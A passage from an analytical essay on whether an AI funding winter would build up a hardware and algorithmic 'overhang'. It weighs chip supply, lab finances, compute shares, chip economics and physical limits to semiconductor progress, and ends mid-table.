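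The evidence for this reply was much stronger by 2026 than when RobertM wrote. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of the year and that serving its models to customers cost $2.4 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's second-quarter revenue was about twice its total compute bill, and that it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. A company in this position could keep researchers employed for years without new investors, as long as its customers stayed.

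These customers can leave, however. About 80% of that revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of their contracts let them cut back or cancel with little or no notice. Anthropic had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future sales, less than it had earned in the previous six months. Tully counts $630 billion of agreements for computing capacity, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. That $441 billion is more than twice the total of its cash and the $81 billion from its November share sale. The payments fall due over years, and they would keep money flowing to data centres and chipmakers after a downturn began, as RobertM's critic said of existing commitments, but they could also bankrupt Anthropic.

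Loyal customers alone would not sustain the demand for chips. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts the company's total expense in that category for the half-year at $8.945 billion. If the $2.4 billion fairly measures the cost of serving customers, that work took roughly a quarter of the total. A company that stopped developing new models and only ran its old ones would then need about three quarters less compute. This weakens the reply for a strict pause as well as for a winter, though usage was growing quickly and the share is from one company.

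The strength of the reply depends on the kind of winter. If lenders and shareholders refuse to finance more data centres while customers keep paying, as could happen after the sell-off Cahn described, the largest laboratories would shrink to what they can afford from sales. They would keep many of their people and continue learning from moderately large training runs, which would also use some of the cheaper hardware. If customers lose interest, revenue, usage data and recruitment all fall at once, and RobertM's argument applies nearly in full.

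### Whether other research would continue

In a second reply, one of RobertM's readers accepted that the argument would hold if all AI research were paused, but considered such a pause unrealistic. A limit on only the largest training runs would let nearly all other research continue, and the reader thought about 90% of the overhang problem would remain.

Some proposals would close this gap deliberately. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a regime in which governments prohibit training above a compute threshold, let people keep running existing models, and restrict research that would make the threshold useless. Barnett thinks restricting research would probably be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months, because estimates of how fast algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from 3 to 60 times a year. A winter would include no such restriction,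 so anyone who could find a salary and some chips could work on algorithms.

Researchers might not need many chips to make progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in each original paper. Researchers could have developed about half of them with only eight H100s, or with only the compute that trained GPT-2, a 2019 model. The experiments that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the translation company with 1,000 chips could perform in 100 seconds. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise argues that researchers could keep improving models even if the world's total compute stopped growing.

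Barnett counted only published experiments, so his estimates leave out failed attempts and innovations that companies kept secret. The compute used to develop a typical innovation was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend it would reach around 1,000 H100s in 2028. During an AI winter, it may be easier to rent those chips than to pay the researchers.

A more serious difficulty is that small experiments may not reveal much progress. An earlier study estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Using extrapolations to larger scales and results from other research,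 they reconstructed a gain of 3,360 times. Two changes accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale: the move from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both bring larger gains when a developer has more compute, so if compute stopped growing, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms would stop too.

But this finding can also support the case for a rebound. In these experiments, transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach an easy level of performance, 29 times less to reach a harder one, and, by extrapolation, about 77 times less at the scale of 2017. During a winter, a researcher might find a method that looks eight times more efficient on a few rented chips, then proves many times more efficient than that once somebody can pay for a large run. Such ideas would survive a winter far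 more easily than teams or supply chains.

Developers would still have to find out which ideas work at scale. Many methods that help small models do nothing for large ones, and Barnett notes that testing an innovation at scale may take much more compute than discovering it. After a long winter, developers would have years of promising results from small models but little idea which to use in a very expensive one. The sensible way to find out is a series of increasingly large training runs, each of which takes months.

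## The case that current spending leaves little computing power unused

If AI developers already use nearly all the compute that money can quickly buy, an AI winter would begin with almost no hardware overhang, and any significant overhang would have to build up during the winter. In 2020, the largest technology companies could have paid for far larger training runs than anyone had tried. Most of the evidence on chips and spending suggests that the boom has since used up that spare capacity, although a good deal of the world's AI compute still goes to users other than the leading developers.

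### The unused budgets of 2020

OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, cost an estimated $5 million in compute to train. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), Andy Jones compared this with the very roughly $100 billion a year that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending on research and capital equipment, which is 20,000 times as much. Jones thought such companies could plausibly pay for training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger, and expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and others, with timelines "measured in months".

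The supply of chips was a tighter limit than money. Jones estimated that the chips needed for GPT-3 were about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a run 100 times larger would have taken a whole quarter's sales. Several companies attempting such runs at the same time could have exhausted the supply, and Jones doubted that manufacturers could increase it much within months.

Nine months later Jones conceded that results had fallen well short of the forecast. Epoch AI has since found that the compute used to train leading language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes almost three years. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times the 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP that a reader of Jones's post gave for GPT-3. Jones was right that companies would pay for such large runs, but wrong about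 how soon. By then the companies had also paid for better chips and far more of them, so they were not relying only on computing power that was unused in 2020.

Jones attributed the delay to people with large budgets being much harder to persuade than expected. In the discussion of the post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern added that Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, did not share OpenAI's belief that models would keep improving as they grew. About two years later, Gwern judged that both had moved far closer to that belief.

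This delay counts against the idea that one striking result after a winter would quickly bring investors back. GPT-3 was such a result, but the companies best placed to act on it took years to do so, even though there had been no recent AI bust to make investors wary.

### From surplus to shortage

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had a much faster effect. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, Steve Newman (2026) attributes the speed of the boom to resources that already existed. Manufacturers were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and their factories could easily switch to new designs. Vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had moved from paper to computers, where AI could take it over. Newman compares this to the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because many people already had computers, modems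 and telephone lines.

Spending rose within months. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. A product that soon had an enormous number of users evidently persuaded investors when GPT-3 had not. This is evidence that spending could recover quickly after an AI winter, provided that some company has a product to sell.

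Newman writes that the world's supply of AI compute has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, which is probably too high. The same essay gives a doubling time of seven months, which implies about 170-fold growth by May 2026, and Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year gives nearly the same answer. Dividing today's total by the sales that Epoch AI records for early 2022 gives a larger ratio, but it overstates growth because the starting figure leaves out every chip already in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that its records begin in 2022 for Nvidia and later for other makers.

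Even 170-fold growth did not keep up with demand. AI agents, which can work for minutes or hours on a single instruction, use far more compute than a chatbot. A software engineer who runs several agents can use more compute in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. By spring 2026, AI companies were tightening usage limits or charging by use, and rents were rising even for four-year-old H100s. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that record capital spending was still not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though computation was quickly getting cheaper.

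Rationing is good evidence that few AI chips stand idle, since a company with spare machines has little reason to ration its product. It's weaker evidence about training, because a developer that is short of chips for its customers could still enlarge its next training run by serving fewer customers.

A winter would refill some of the reserves Newman describes. Factories that lost AI orders would make other chips, as they did before 2022, and could switch back when the orders returned. But a winter would not produce another unused store of digital text, because developers have already trained their models on much of what exists.

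### What the largest buyers are spending

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

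Voronoi's *Ranked* puts shipments by the five largest chip designers at about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If shipments kept growing at the same pace, cumulative sales would have passed 40 million by the end of September 2026, about double the total nine months earlier. Google, at least, has kept up that pace. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of its TPUs doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents.

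Forecasts of spending rose during 2026. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion on capital investments in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. By the end of October, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the 2026 plans of five technology giants at up to $828 billion. The research firm TrendForce, which counts nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, estimates $886.7 billion for 2026, about 90% more than in 2025, and about $1.3 trillion for 2027 (*Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype*, 2026).

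The buyers are also nearing the limit of what their operations can fund. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. In 2020, a company of this kind could have paid to train GPT-3 a thousand times over without much strain. AI spending is now nearly 1% of world output, so a hundredfold increase would nearly equal everything the world produces in a year.

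This limits how much returning investors could add after a winter. They might restore the old budgets, or spend a few times as much if the economy had grown and AI looked profitable. They couldn't repeat the increase that followed 2020, so the rest of any jump would have to come from cheaper chips, chips left over from before the winter, or better methods.

### How much chip production AI already takes

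An AI chip needs logic (the silicon that does the arithmetic), high-bandwidth memory to feed it data quickly, and advanced packaging to join the two. Each has its own production lines. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most of the remaining logic goes into phones, computers and networking equipment.

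AI companies use a low share of logic chips and could in principle get about eight times as many by outbidding phone makers, but the extra chips would be useless to them without the memory and packaging to go with them.

The 90% shares are weak evidence of scarcity, because manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging almost exclusively for AI, so AI would take nearly all of both even in a slump. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) provides better evidence, reporting that all three main makers of this memory have effectively sold out. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an executive at another, Micron, said in December 2025 that the gap between demand and supply was the most significant in 25 years in the industry.

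AI now takes memory from other products too, which has already made laptops and phones more expensive. Newman cites an analyst's forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's production of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. At that share, AI couldn't double its use by outbidding other customers, so growth on that scale would have to wait for new factories.

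### Compute that other users hold

The main evidence against the view that the reserve has gone is that the leading developers do not use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five with the most compute were using at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% confidence interval |
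|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These medians add up to about 6.1 million. The five developers' share of all working chips depends on how long buyers take to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were working at the end of 2025, and the five used 38% of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were working, and the share is 51%. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably had less than half.

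The rest is mostly in use elsewhere. Smaller developers use some of it, and other companies use some to run models that anyone can download. Some also goes to AI for images, biology and robotics, and to recommender systems, which choose the posts and adverts people see on social networks. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta divided its chips about equally between recommender systems and its most advanced AI work. Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business.

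A developer with enough money can take over some of this compute quickly. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its larger neighbour, Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone had a quarter as much compute as Anthropic had been using at the end of 2025. But the price was up to $15 billion a year, almost as much as OpenAI spent on compute in 2025. Chips that others control are therefore part of the overhang only for a developer that can outbid their current users.

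The laboratories also have some slack. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between serving customers and research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If OpenAI had put all 1.74 million of its H100-equivalents into one 100-day run, with each doing 400 trillion useful operations per second, the run would have used about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 12 times as much as Grok 4's.

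On the same assumptions, the world's 16 million working H100-equivalents could together have done a training run about 110 times as large as Grok 4's. A hardware overhang of roughly 10 to 100 times therefore still existed in theory at the end of 2025, though the true gap may be smaller because companies now rarely disclose their largest runs. OpenAI would have had to stop serving customers and running experiments for more than three months to use even the lower end of that range. Using all of it would have required taking every AI chip from its owner and making data centres on several continents work as one machine.

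This reserve will probably shrink if the boom continues. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry. In an illustrative calculation by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of world AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production. A winter beginning in 2031 would then start with much less compute to redirect than one beginning in 2027.

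An AI winter would not free all of this computing power either. Chips used to select adverts for Instagram earn money whether or not investors believe in AI, so Meta would have little reason to sell them cheaply. The chips most likely to become available are those whose AI customers leave or whose owners go out of business.

### Altman's case for using the hardware sooner

Altman's 2023 case for building AGI early, before a compute overhang develops, depends on AI developers keeping the world's hardware in use. If they do, he argues, change will come in smaller steps, and society will have time to adapt to each. The shortage of 2026 fits the condition about hardware use fairly well.

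Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Besides objecting on the basis of thresholds and the hardware freed when training ends, they argue that gradual arrival would do little good. In their view, developers grow AIs rather than design them, and nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that reliably cares about what its makers intend. They think releasing smarter systems as fast as possible doesn't teach anyone how to do this. Belrose's case against a pause assumes the opposite, that researchers make AI safe largely by watching real systems and correcting them. The value of avoiding an overhang therefore depends heavily on whether researchers can learn from extra time with each generation of AI.

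The hardware expansion that led Yudkowsky and Soares to call Altman's argument an excuse was large. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute grew about 17-fold over the same period. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Buying chips and using them immediately does not create an overhang in the newer sense, which concerns training. But Altman's argument was about running copies of an AI, and every additional chip makes that problem worse, because a later breakthrough in efficiency could be used across all the new data centres. The accusation therefore has some force, though it shows an inconsistency in the argument rather than what Altman believed in 2023.

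The argument also assumes that hardware accumulates regardless of what AI developers do. That was roughly true when they bought few chips. In the second quarter of 2022, Nvidia recorded sales of about 71,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips, according to Epoch AI, compared with the 4.5 million that the five largest designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. AI's success attracted the money for most of that increase, so the effort to build AI sooner has produced far more hardware than it used up. A longer boom therefore leaves less compute unused at the start of a winter but more chips that could fall idle during it.

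### Whether the fall in AI shares has reduced investment

AI shares fell sharply between October and December 2026. Evidence up to 8 December shows lower forecasts for some companies but no fall in the industry's actual investment.

The largest buyers kept spending as the fall began. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon reported results in the last week of October, and Kitson (2026), in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*, writes that each signalled it would keep investing in data centres and chips. Those statements came before weeks of lower prices, so they do not show how the companies responded to them. An earlier fall, in July, had taken the Nasdaq 10% below its June peak, but the build-out continued.

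Smaller companies that depend on outside finance are in a weaker position. "Neoclouds" such as CoreWeave, which buy AI chips mainly to rent them out, have to pay for the chips long before the rent comes in. Prior's *Bloomberg Intelligence Slashes Neocloud Spending Outlook 40%* (2026) reports that in early December the research service Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast for spending by neoclouds and data centre developers from 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, to $754.8 billion. CFi.CN's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026), a Chinese financial report, attributes the cut to more expensive borrowing, difficulty getting permits and construction delays. It adds that the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo thought growth in AI spending by the largest cloud companies might have peaked.

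The cut comes to about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what TrendForce expects the nine largest cloud companies to spend in 2027. Even neoclouds can still raise money. On the day their shares fell in response to the new forecast, CoreWeave announced that the trading firm Jane Street would invest another $3 billion in it.

An AI winter, as defined here, would require a much deeper fall in spending. TrendForce's figures imply that the nine cloud companies spent about $467 billion in 2025, so halving their 2026 spending would bring it only slightly below the 2025 level. That would be a disaster for many chipmakers and their lenders, but the companies would still be buying AI chips on the scale of 2025, when the world's stock of AI compute tripled.

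## Whether computing keeps getting cheaper while AI funding is low

An AI winter could lead to a sudden jump in AI only if each new generation of chips does more computation per dollar than the last. Somebody has to pay for developing those better chips, and physics limits how much further they can improve regardless of funding.

### Who pays for better chips

AI researchers bought so few chips in the 1970s and 1980s that the two earlier winters made almost no difference to the chip industry. Businesses, and later households, bought faster processors for accounts, word processing and games. Cheap general-purpose computers even helped start the second winter, since by 1987 an ordinary desktop could match a Lisp machine at a fraction of its price.

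Gamers later paid for much of the progress in graphics chips. Epoch AI examined 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that arithmetic speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, the rate Belrose assumed for a policy pause. AI made up a small share of demand for most of those years, so this rate is a rough guide to how fast chipmakers can improve speed per dollar without AI funding.

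The industry now depends on AI far more. Nvidia's data-centre division, which sells AI chips and the equipment that connects them, took in $15 billion in the year to January 2023. It has supplied more than 80% of the company's revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion (93%) came from the data-centre division and the rest from what the company calls edge computing (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

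TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, has a wider range of customers. Its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) shows that high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 53% of revenue at the end of 2024. By the third quarter of 2026 the share was 68%, with smartphones at 21%, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*. These figures somewhat overstate AI's share, because the category also covers processors for personal computers and game consoles, according to Tom's Hardware.

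TSMC's revenue from phone chips was just under $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost exactly the same as a year earlier. Its total revenue rose 41% over the same period, to $46.7 billion, according to 黃 (2026), *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. Nearly all the growth therefore came from high-performance computing.

This money pays for new manufacturing processes, which cost billions of dollars to develop, and new plants, which can cost tens of billions, according to Kumar (2025), in *AI helped save the chip industry*. *台积电法说会*, 张's report on TSMC's October call with investors, says the company plans $60 billion to $64 billion of capital spending in 2026 and has almost 25 construction projects under way. TSMC's sales outside high-performance computing bring in about $60 billion a year at the latest quarterly rate, which would roughly cover that capital spending but leave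 nothing for wages, materials or electricity.

### What a collapse in orders would stop

Chip research would probably survive a moderate winter. If Nvidia's data-centre sales halved, its total revenue would still be $62 billion a quarter, more than the $57 billion of a year earlier. Its operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same three months.

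Even a much deeper fall would not necessarily end the research. If data-centre sales dropped by 90% and price cuts reduced Nvidia's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products) from 75% to 50%, the company would take in about $19 billion a quarter. It would have $9.5 billion left after production costs, just about enough to cover its operating expenses at their present level.

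The larger danger to Nvidia is its commitments to buy supplies, which have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, about 13 times the cost of the goods it sold in the latest quarter. If customers disappeared, Nvidia might have to pay for parts it could not use, or renegotiate with suppliers who also needed the money. Those payments could use up the research budget, but they would also leave Nvidia with many chips to sell cheaply.

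TSMC would probably cut construction before research. Its operating expenses, including research, are 7.8% of revenue, or about $3.6 billion a quarter, while it spends about $15 billion a quarter on plants and equipment. TSMC has $126 billion in cash and securities, according to AlphaSense, which could pay for two years of construction at the 2026 rate, but it would have little reason to build more factories if the ones it had were idle.

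If TSMC cuts plant construction, it can make fewer chips later, but each chip won't necessarily be worse. A developer with new money after the winter might find excellent chips on the market but have to wait two years for them. New plants affect price-performance mainly when they introduce a new manufacturing process, and those plants are usually the most expensive to build.

Several generations of improvement are already close to completion. Nvidia began shipping its Vera Rubin systems in 2026, and in 2025 it announced successors for 2027 and 2028. TSMC expects trial production of a new process, A14, in 2027 and full production in 2028. According to 张, more customers are helping to develop A14 than were helping with TSMC's current 2-nanometre process at the same stage. Companies that have already spent most of the money a design requires have good reason to finish it, even in a slump.

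If a winter began in 2027, better chips would therefore probably come out in its first two or three years. Improvements after about 2030 would depend on what companies spent during the winter. Because progress is most likely to slow in those later years, a longer winter would probably build up less computing power than it would if chips kept improving exponentially.

### Whether games, phones and inference could pay instead

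RobertM's critics replied that gamers and users of existing models would keep Nvidia in business. Nvidia's accounts support this reply more than the 93% share suggests. Its edge-computing sales now run at about $33 billion a year, more than twice its data-centre sales in 2022, when the H100 came out. Even with only a few of its present customers, Nvidia could still be large enough to develop a major new chip.

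Kumar argues that those customers would not pay for the most advanced manufacturing. Outside AI, few people want to buy more expensive chips, and much of the technology in AI processors has little use elsewhere. Kumar expects that without AI, new manufacturing processes would cost more and more while bringing smaller and smaller improvements. Part of Kumar's 2025 article relies on signs that AI was stalling. Later models have made those signs out of date, but the argument about who would pay for chips does not depend on them.

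If AI orders fell, the parts of an AI chip that kept improving would depend on which other customers remained. Phones need small, efficient transistors, and any better manufacturing process that phone makers pay for can also make AI chips. Gaming cards need fast parallel arithmetic, but they don't need the high-bandwidth memory or the links between thousands of chips that large training runs require. Progress on high-bandwidth memory would slow most if AI orders stopped, because nearly all of it goes into AI chips.

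Spending on inference would fund better memory and links between chips, because running a large model needs both. If customers kept using AI while lenders refused to finance expansion, most of the incentive to improve AI chips would therefore remain. Nvidia would still lose some buyers, especially neoclouds that depend on outside finance. Neoclouds, industry and other businesses together supplied $47.5 billion of its data-centre revenue in the latest quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. If customers lost interest in AI products as well, only games, phones and ordinary computing would be left to fund better chips, and the chips that improved fastest would be less suited to training.

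### Price cuts without better technology

AI chips could become much cheaper even if nobody improved them, because their makers earn unusually high profits. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 chip costs about $6,400 to produce. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. If orders collapsed, Nvidia could cut the price by two thirds and still charge more for each chip than it costs to produce.

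Buyers would save less than that, because they also have to pay for the server around the chip. A large Nvidia system of the same generation costs roughly $46,000 per chip, of which the chip might account for $35,000. If Nvidia reduced the chip's price to $10,000 and everything else still cost $11,000, the total would fall to $21,000, and a dollar would buy 2.2 times as much computing power. At the 2.5-year doubling rate, technical progress would take almost three years to produce the same gain.

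Suppliers could also cut their prices, since their profits are part of the $6,400. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, 6.9 percentage points higher than a year before, according to 黃. But a factory running at half capacity costs nearly as much to own as a full one, so its cost per chip rises in a slump. TSMC could sell below that cost for a while to keep its machines busy, as long as the price covered materials and labour.

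Google and Amazon have already made some of this saving by designing their own chips and paying manufacturers much less than Nvidia charges. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI rated Google's TPU v6e at 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. The comparison favors Google because it uses what Google pays for its chips, not what an outside customer would pay. Still, it suggests that a winter would cut prices more for companies that buy from Nvidia than for those that design their own chips.

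Price cuts that come out of sellers' profits have two weaknesses as a cause of a later jump. Sellers can give up the same profit only once, and a rush of buyers could push prices back up when funding returns. Developers would gain most by buying during the slump, when few of them have money. A lasting cut would need stronger competition, which is possible now that Google has begun selling TPUs directly to other companies.

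Lower profits also leave less money for research. Nvidia's profits could fall a lot before it had to cut research, since it pays shareholders about three times its operating expenses, but smaller chip designers may have to choose between cutting prices and developing the next chip.

### Why smaller transistors no longer bring cheap progress

A chip computes by turning transistors, tiny electrical switches, on and off. For decades manufacturers made transistors smaller, so each chip held more of them and could do more arithmetic. In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu modelled how long this could continue. They studied 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores, the units that do arithmetic in parallel, explained almost all the improvement.

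Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assumed that transistors can shrink to between 0.7 nanometres, a few atoms across, and about 3 nanometres. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, until the cores become too simple to work well. In the median forecast, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and designers can no longer add cores this way after 2033. The forecast has the performance of top GPUs then levelling off at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic. An H100 already reaches about 7 × 10¹³ by this measure.

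The forecast leaves out important ways to improve AI chips, including the specialised circuits that do most AI arithmetic and chips with several layers of transistors. Its measure of size is also fairly imprecise, because the "3 nanometres" in the name of a manufacturing process is no longer the length of anything on the chip. In that process, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart. A 2022 industry roadmap projected that this distance would fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037, which would fit about 1.6 times as many transistors into the same area if the other dimension shrank by the same proportion.

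Several physical problems make it difficult to shrink transistors further. The first that Constantin describes in *The Transistor Cliff* is that smaller transistors take less energy to switch, so eventually random motion from heat can switch them by accident. One estimate puts the limit for silicon at a gate 4 to 5 nanometres long. Other materials might allow smaller gates, and a Chinese team has reported one of 0.34 nanometres, but making one in a laboratory doesn't show that billions can be made on every chip.

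Printing the circuits is another problem. Manufacturers do this by projecting ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and light cannot easily draw details much finer than half its wavelength. In 2023 Constantin cited a prediction that this method would reach its limits around 2029. TSMC, the largest manufacturer, plans to start using a more precise type of machine, High-NA, in 2030, so it evidently expects finer printing to be worth paying for after that date.

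Cost may matter more to the forecast than any of these limits. Constantin reports one consultancy's estimates that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and later rose. Smaller transistors still make chips faster and more efficient, but buyers pay for those gains. Much of the later improvement in computation per dollar had to come from better use of each transistor.

### Energy, heat and memory

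Every operation uses electricity, and almost all of it turns into heat. An H100 uses up to 700 watts on about 8 square centimetres of silicon. If designers put twice as many transistors in that space without reducing the energy each one uses, the chip would produce twice as much heat and soon need to run more slowly. Stacking chips makes this worse because heat from the middle has farther to travel. Memory is especially sensitive to heat because it loses data faster when warm and has to refresh it more often, which generates more heat.

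Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much less energy an operation could use with today's basic type of chip. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for sending signals along wires:

Energy per operation = (Q × N) + (C × L × W × V²)

*Q* is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and *N* is the number of switches per operation. *C* is the wire's capacitance per metre (how much charge it takes to raise its voltage), *L* is the average length of a wire, *W* is the number of wires used and *V* is the voltage. The energy lost in wires depends on the square of the voltage, so reducing the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.5 would roughly halve that loss. But a transistor no longer switches cleanly between on and off if the voltage is too low, which limits the savings.

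Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a plausible range and calculated the result for many random combinations. Their central estimate was that chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100. Their shorter account gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times. Energy efficiency has been doubling roughly every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take until the early 2040s, so a five- or ten-year winter beginning soon would probably end before chips reached this limit.

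Electricity is also still a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculated that running an H100 at full power for five years would cost about $3,000 in electricity, a tenth of what the chip cost in 2023. A lower chip price alone could therefore make the H100's computation at most 11 times cheaper, because even if the chip were free, the total cost would fall only from about $33,000 to $3,000.

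Moving data uses far more energy than arithmetic. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, one 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while fetching a single bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching a whole 16-bit number therefore takes around 500 times as much energy as using it once. Designers reduce this energy use by keeping data on the chip and using each number many times before fetching another.

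Memory has also fallen behind in speed. According to Constantin, arithmetic speed rose about 90,000-fold in 20 years, while the rate at which ordinary memory supplies data rose only 30-fold. Constantin calculated that if this became the main constraint, training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030 and something like GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, after developers had avoided the limit by buying more chips with high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory in layers next to the processor, and by writing software that fetches data less often.

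Progress on memory seems to have continued in 2026. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the arithmetic capacity of the world's chips grew 2.6-fold. The difference reflects gains in memory and in the links between chips, which arithmetic capacity does not measure. These gains make the funding problem worse, because some of the fastest recent improvement has been in the components with the fewest customers outside AI.

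### Gains that chipmakers can make only once

Specialisation is one of two sources of improvement that have become more important since cheaper transistors stopped driving progress. A general-purpose processor uses much of its silicon and energy to select and schedule instructions, while an AI chip uses most of its resources to multiply and add large tables of numbers. Once a chip does little else, there is not much general-purpose circuitry left to remove.

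Ho and colleagues calculated roughly how much chips can still improve. If a third of an H100's 80 billion transistors work on 16-bit arithmetic, the chip uses about 49,000 transistors for each operation it completes per clock cycle. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs perhaps 4,800. Removing everything else would therefore give about a tenfold improvement, but a real chip could not achieve all of it because it still has to control the multipliers and supply them with data.

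The other source of gains is lower precision. AI models can often work with less precise numbers than engineering or scientific programs need, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Going from 32 bits to 4 halves the number of bits three times, for about an eightfold gain. It can be halved only twice more before reaching a single bit, and Epoch AI thinks developers had already taken most of the easy gains by 2025.

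Chipmakers can still make packages larger. TSMC now makes packages with five times the area that a lithography machine can print at once, and is developing versions with 9 and 14 times that area. Larger packages allow more processors and memory to work closely together, which helps with large models. But they don't necessarily make computation cheaper, because a package with three times as much silicon and memory also costs much more to make.

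### How fast price-performance is improving

Despite these limits, AI chips were still becoming better value by the end of 2025. Epoch AI divided the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid, and found that computing power per dollar had grown 49% a year since 2023. The measure adjusts for inflation and for precision, so a chip does not score better just because it uses fewer bits. The table compares this rate with the older GPU trends and shows the gain after five years at each rate.

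| Hardware | Years | Time to double performance per dollar | Gain in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years | 4 times |
| Top GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.95 years | 3.2 times |
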